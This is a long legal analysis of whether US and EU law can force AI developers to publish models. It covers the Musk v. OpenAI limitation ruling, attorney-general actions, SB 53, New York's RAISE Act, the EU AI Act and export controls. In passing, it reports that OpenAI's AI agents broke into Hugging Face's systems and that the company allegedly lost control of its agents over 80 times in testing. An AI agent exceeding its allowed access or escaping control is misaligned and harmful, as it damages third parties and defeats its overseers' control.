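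The January 2026 ruling dealt with open source directly. OpenAI had asked the judge to reject the trust claim without a trial, so she had to view the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk. On that basis, she found a genuine dispute over whether he had attached both terms. It did not matter that the terms matched what OpenAI was already doing.

This was a limited success for Musk. The judge cited Musk's own testimony for his claim that he had attached the two terms. A 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave his account some support. Scott wrote that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's big donors had funded "an open effort" so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email is useful evidence of how an outsider understood the donations, but Scott was guessing at what the donors wanted.

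Musk would probably have found the open-source term harder to prove than the nonprofit one, because the evidence about the nonprofit structure was much stronger. Greg Brockman wrote in private notes in November 2017 that if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months after promising otherwise, "then it was a lie". The judge described nothing comparable about open source. Musk would also have had to explain the certificate's qualifications and his "Yup" to Ilya Sutskever's email about sharing less science as AI advanced.

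Even if Musk had proved a promise of openness, a court would still have had to decide what "open source" covered. His claim did not depend on an exact meaning, because by the time of the trial he was asking the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure, and neither remedy would have required OpenAI to release a model.

### Why Musk's claims came too late

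California allows three years to bring a fraud claim, and the same limit decided the trust claim at trial. The period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or learns enough that he should have discovered it. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so either claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the wrong before 5 August 2021. His unjust enrichment claim, that OpenAI had unfairly kept the benefit of his money, had a two-year limit, so its cut-off was August 2022.

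| Date | What Musk did or learned |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Threatens to stop funding OpenAI; later testifies that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled" |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him proposed terms for the for-profit company |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft announcement of the company |
| July 2019 | OpenAI announces Microsoft's $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Makes his last payment; publicly criticises Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 |
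| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the trust claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion; Musk says he discovered the full extent of the change that year |
| 5 August 2024 | Files the federal lawsuit |

Musk plausibly argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it was moving out of the nonprofit. When Altman wrote to Musk about the company in March 2019, he said investors understood they should never expect a profit. There was no evidence that Altman told him about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets. The judge therefore left the question for trial.

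The three-year time limit was a particular problem for the open-source term, because OpenAI had publicly withheld GPT-3's weights. In September 2020 Musk commented that the exclusive licence "does seem like the opposite of open". If the three years began then, they ended in September 2023, about eleven months before he filed this suit. His first lawsuit would also have been too late, by five months.

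On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge, but she agreed with it and dismissed the trust and unjust enrichment claims, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The related claim against Microsoft failed too. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk had created a trust, whether openness was one of its terms, or whether OpenAI had broken it.

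Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Musk might also have to wait. A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment on every claim, unless the judge enters an earlier one on some of them, and in January 2026 the case still had a second phase that included antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims. The docket of the federal appeals court in San Francisco would show whether Musk has filed an appeal.

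The verdict doesn't protect OpenAI from the attorney general. California gives that office ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so a claim based on the company's creation in March 2019 could remain possible until March 2029, and one based on the April 2020 amendment to the certificate until April 2030. The attorney general reserved his rights in the 2025 agreement, but some claims would be awkward for him to bring because he reviewed the restructuring and agreed not to object.

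### How a donor could make openness enforceable

A donor can get more certainty by putting the condition in a signed agreement with the charity. If a donor offers Northlake $10 million to train a model, the agreement could require Northlake to publish the weights and training code within twelve months of finishing the model, under a licence that lets anyone change and redistribute them. It could allow Northlake to delay for safety reasons if an outside reviewer agrees. It could also name another open laboratory to receive any unspent money if Northlake breaks its promise.

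Sending the money to another charity is usually better than returning it to the donor, because a realistic chance of getting a gift back can make the donor lose the tax deduction. The donor should also pay Northlake directly rather than through a donor-advised fund, because sponsors of these funds generally don't let donors attach binding conditions to grants.

A donor who pays in instalments can stop paying if the charity breaks its promise, without going to court. Musk used this remedy in 2017, when he stopped his quarterly gifts to OpenAI. But withholding money only gives a donor influence while the charity still needs it. By 2019 OpenAI could raise $1 billion from Microsoft, and no individual donor had much influence over it.

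### What attorneys general have pursued

Several groups have asked attorneys general to intervene at OpenAI, and those of California and Delaware have done so. The table gives the legal basis for each step and what the person or office taking it wanted.

| Date | Step | Legal basis | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Public Citizen writes to California's attorney general | Supervision of charities | An investigation of whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status |
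| April 2025 | Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petition California's attorney general | Supervision of charities | Protection for the nonprofit's charitable assets |
| October 2025 | California and Delaware agree not to object to the restructuring | Supervision of charities | Nonprofit control, a safety mission and fair treatment of the nonprofit |
| Autumn 2026 | Delaware serves a subpoena | Investigative powers; a subpoena makes no legal claim | Information |
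| November 2026 | California sues the nonprofit and the company | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

None of these steps was meant to make OpenAI release its technology. Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* (2024) covers the first request. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* later opposed OpenAI's plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, and argued that the whole enterprise had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. That complaint is about who controls the business and who benefits from it, so an attorney general could accept it completely without requiring OpenAI to release any of its models.

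The 2025 agreements came closer to addressing openness, but according to Delaware News (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings wanted fair access to OpenAI's technology for the nonprofit, not the public.

California's 2026 lawsuit came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit as a defendant but relies on laws that also apply to ordinary businesses. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*,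 2026).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found 1,000 violations by each of the two defendants, they would owe $5 million in total, a small sum for OpenAI. The court orders would matter more and would probably require tighter control of experimental models.

The Unfair Competition Law could also apply to statements about openness. If a laboratory advertised that it published all its models while secretly keeping the best ones, an attorney general could sue without proving a charitable trust or tracing a donation. But the laboratory could comply by correcting the advertisement, without releasing the models. Such a claim against OpenAI would be weak today, because the company tells customers that its strongest models are available only through paid access.

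*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) links Delaware's subpoena to the same incident. Delaware could also act later under charity law or the 2025 conditions if it found that the nonprofit's directors had ignored their safety duties, or under consumer law if it found misleading statements to customers.

Other states have focused on users' safety. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several had sent OpenAI a joint subpoena about it. Florida's Attorney General has sued under a state law against unfair trade practices, alleging that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence. Any state can bring such a case against any developer, whether or not a nonprofit controls it.

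OpenAI's critics, too, have been asking for things other than the release of its technology. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed eight subjects that the company should cover in its first annual report on its mission, including how the safety committee had used its powers and how directors had handled divided loyalties. The list did not include publishing models or research.

An attorney general who accuses OpenAI of handling dangerous models carelessly would find it hard to argue in another case that OpenAI must give the same models to everyone. An obsolete model such as GPT-3 does not raise this conflict. An attorney general could reasonably ask why the nonprofit has not tried to get GPT-3 published, but publication would give the public a model of mostly historical interest.

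## Checking the disclosure laws that apply whatever the legal form

Most laws that require AI developers to disclose technical information apply based on the model's size, the developer's revenue or its sources of funding, and tax status hardly matters. These laws mainly require safety reports, descriptions of training data and notice of serious incidents. A developer can nearly always comply while keeping its model weights private.

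### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates developers of the most advanced models. It applies to any "person" who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It doesn't exempt nonprofits. A developer has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act doesn't define revenue, so it is unclear whether donations count.

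Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report covers, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must publish a framework for managing that risk, follow it, and review it every year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to create, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

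"Deploy" means making a model available to others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights and selling access both trigger the report. The Act doesn't require developers to do either, and the framework must describe how the developer keeps people from stealing or altering unreleased weights. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

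Some of the information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. The public cannot get these reports through a records request.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Catastrophic harm and some kinds of deception by a model also count. In the November 2026 lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI may not have had to report most of these episodes under SB 53. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information,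 blog posts and redacted messages.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller developer above the computing threshold must publish its transparency report but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't.

Northlake, the invented nonprofit with $30 million to train a model, would probably fall below SB 53's threshold. If it rents chips for $2 an hour and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, its budget would buy 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly a fifth of the threshold.

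A separate California law would still apply to Northlake. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), developers of generative AI available to Californians must post documentation of their training data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no computing threshold. Northlake would have to describe its training data but would not have to release it.

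### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

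The amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they define large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents, and large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

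New York's requirements could become more detailed without another vote by the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office would presumably need clearer authority to order a developer to publish model weights.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, and an auditor may learn far more about a developer than the public does. Private individuals cannot sue under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

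### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress could replace much of this. The Great American AI Act, a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also contained federal requirements for frontier models, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as the draft's most important provisions for many developers.

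The sponsors later reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed the override. Their announcement, on Capitol Releases, describes duties much like those in Illinois: publishing safety frameworks, undergoing independent audits, and reporting incidents to a new Commerce Department official. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The draft would let the federal government stop a release, which is the opposite of requiring one.

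None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Developers should therefore assume that SB 53 applies and prepare for New York's Act to take effect in January.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including US nonprofits and developers who charge nothing. Its duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from these duties.

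A developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Only the training summary has to be public. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, but officials must protect trade secrets.

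The Act exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that charges for the model loses this exemption. The exemption mostly saves paperwork, so it is unlikely to persuade a company to release a model that earns billions.

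The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to regulators. Northlake's model, at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed this threshold but not that of California's SB 53, which is ten times higher. Giving the weights away wouldn't change how the Act treats the model, and neither would Northlake's tax exemption. The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, but Northlake couldn't rely on that once it offered its model to the public.

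### Public-access conditions on federal grants

A laboratory that accepts federal research money usually has to make the resulting papers free to read. In 2022 the White House told agencies to require free access to papers and the data behind them as soon as the papers are published, and to have these policies in force by the end of 2025. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has applied its version since July 2025. The conditions come with the grant, so a company that takes one has much the same duty as a university or a charity.

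These policies generally apply once a journal has accepted a paper. They don't require researchers to write one, and sharing a paper's data doesn't necessarily mean sharing a model. Other researchers could reasonably argue for access to a model's weights if they need them to check a claim about its performance. But the general federal rules on grants exclude trade secrets and commercial information from "research data". They also give the government, but not the public, a licence to use grant-funded work for federal purposes.

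An agency can ask for more in a particular award. In 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to a project led by Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit, to build fully open models for scientists. If a laboratory accepts an award whose terms require it to publish the weights, keeping them secret would breach those terms. This is the most realistic way for US law to compel the release of weights, but if the laboratory refused, the agency would be more likely to stop paying than to ask a court to order publication.

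### What OpenAI would have to tell investors

OpenAI's company plans to sell shares to the public, which would require it to disclose much more than it does now. It filed draft documents confidentially in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted Altman as saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". As of 1 December, the company planned to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. It lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it expected. A private sale to wealthy or institutional investors ordinarily needs no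 public prospectus.

For a public offering, US securities rules require OpenAI to file documents publicly at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The documents must describe the business, its main risks and any material legal proceedings. The California lawsuit would be an obvious candidate for disclosure, as would the investigation by 42 attorneys general described in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Alexandru Stan, 2026). In that investigation, New York subpoenaed records about OpenAI's deep-learning models, but OpenAI would need to describe the legal risk to investors, not release the models.

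The attachments may be more useful to someone interested in openness. A company must normally file its certificate of incorporation, its bylaws and its material contracts. Filing OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft could reveal the capability criteria for open-weight releases and whether they still apply. The terms of the nonprofit's warrant might also become public. OpenAI could redact contract terms it treats as confidential, but only if they aren't material to investors.

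Securities law doesn't require a company to give investors its source code or weights. If OpenAI's weights are valuable mainly because competitors lack them, the prospectus might list their theft or publication as a risk. Securities that a charity issues are usually exempt from registration, but OpenAI's company is not a charity, so the exemption would not cover its shares.

### Export controls on weights

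Export controls can prevent a developer from sending technology abroad. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights. In May, two days before developers had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

US export controls therefore do not appear to cover the weights of general-purpose models as a category. A developer that wants to send private weights abroad should still check the current control list, sanctions, and the rules on military technology. For instance, a model trained on secret weapons designs could raise problems that an ordinary chatbot does not.

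The ordinary export rules generally exclude unclassified technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. They also exclude much research that scientists intend to publish. A university laboratory that agrees to keep its results secret for a sponsor can lose the research exclusion and may then need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign colleague. These exclusions favour publication but don't require it.

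### The laws compared, with OpenAI as the example

"No" in the table means that the law does not require the developer to publish the item.

| Law | Paper | Code | Weights | Training-data summary | Safety report | Are nonprofits treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Never | No | Yes, for large developers; a basic report for others above 10²⁶ operations | No |
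| California, training-data law | No | No | Never | Yes | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Never | No | Yes, for large developers | Apparently not |
| Illinois, 2026 law | No | No | Never | No | Yes, for large developers; audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Never, but publishing them can reduce other duties | Yes | Mainly to regulators, above 10²⁵ operations | No |
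| Federal grant conditions | Yes, once a journal accepts it | Only if the award requires it | Only if the award requires it | No, but often the data behind a paper | No | No |
| Securities law | No | No | Never | No | Only risks that matter to investors | Yes, for securities a charity issues itself |
| Export controls | No | No | Never; they can restrict transfers abroad | No | No | No |

OpenAI's duties depend on the model. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly exceeds both computing thresholds, and the company's revenue is far above $500 million. For that model, California requires the safety framework, the full transparency report and the training-data documentation. OpenAI can include the transparency report in the system card it normally publishes with a new model. The EU requires a separate training summary and gives regulators access to further documents. New York's requirements take effect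 in January. Customers and researchers can read what OpenAI publishes under these laws, but they cannot use the laws to obtain the weights.

OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours. On the assumptions used for Northlake, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 per cent of California's threshold. Counting only that training run, the model is also below the EU's threshold. OpenAI can probably use the EU's lighter rules because it published the weights under a permissive licence, but it must still provide a training summary.

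OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, roughly 0.3 per cent of the level at which SB 53 applies, and first offered it about 18 months before the cut-off in California's training-data law. The state laws therefore do not require OpenAI to publish a safety report, a data summary or the weights for the original model. The nonprofit did not train any of these models itself, so its public disclosures are mainly its tax filings. The company must publish an annual report on its mission.
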